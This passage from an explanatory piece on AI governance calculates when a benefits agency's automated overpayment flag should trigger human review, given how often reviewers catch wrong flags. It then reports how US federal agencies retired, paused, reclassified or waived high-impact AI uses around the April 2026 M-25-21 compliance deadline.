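Review quality also changes the break-even threshold. If officials catch only 40% of wrong flags, the expected harm of reviewing a correct award rises from $60 to $720:

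900*p* = 90 + 720(1 − *p*), so 1,620*p* = 810 and *p\** = 50%

The agency should then raise its threshold from 15.6% to 50% until the reviewers improve. That would also make the second checks manageable. At 15.6%, officials would report about 680 overpayments, and checking them all would take more than 500 hours.

Even if the agency reduces the flag to advice, it still reviews a case before making an adverse decision. While the flag is suspended, the agency can keep paying people, and officials can select renewals for review at random or because the evidence conflicts.

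### What federal agencies stopped in 2026

American federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact systems comply with M-25-21 or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. At least five neither replied nor posted an updated inventory of their AI uses.

Some agencies did stop. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but it did not name any. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and kept 90 in operation. The State Department retired one that had been in a pilot.

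Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These may have been sensible corrections, since both of Energy's uses involved Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but reclassification is also the easiest way for an agency to comply.

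Waivers have been rare. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report them, and agencies must also publish a justification, according to the National Law Review. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although the department listed the tool as not high-impact.

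When FedScoop published its account, the Department of Homeland Security had not posted an updated inventory, so the public could not check whether Mobile Fortify met the requirements. The departments of Justice and of Health and Human Services had not posted theirs either.

Under its rules, the invented agency would stop using a flag if reviewers were failing to catch its errors. FedScoop reports no federal agency suspending a system for that reason. Agencies stopped or relabelled systems based on whether they had the required practices in place. But an agency can have a training course, an appeals process and a monitoring plan without knowing how many wrong flags its staff would catch.
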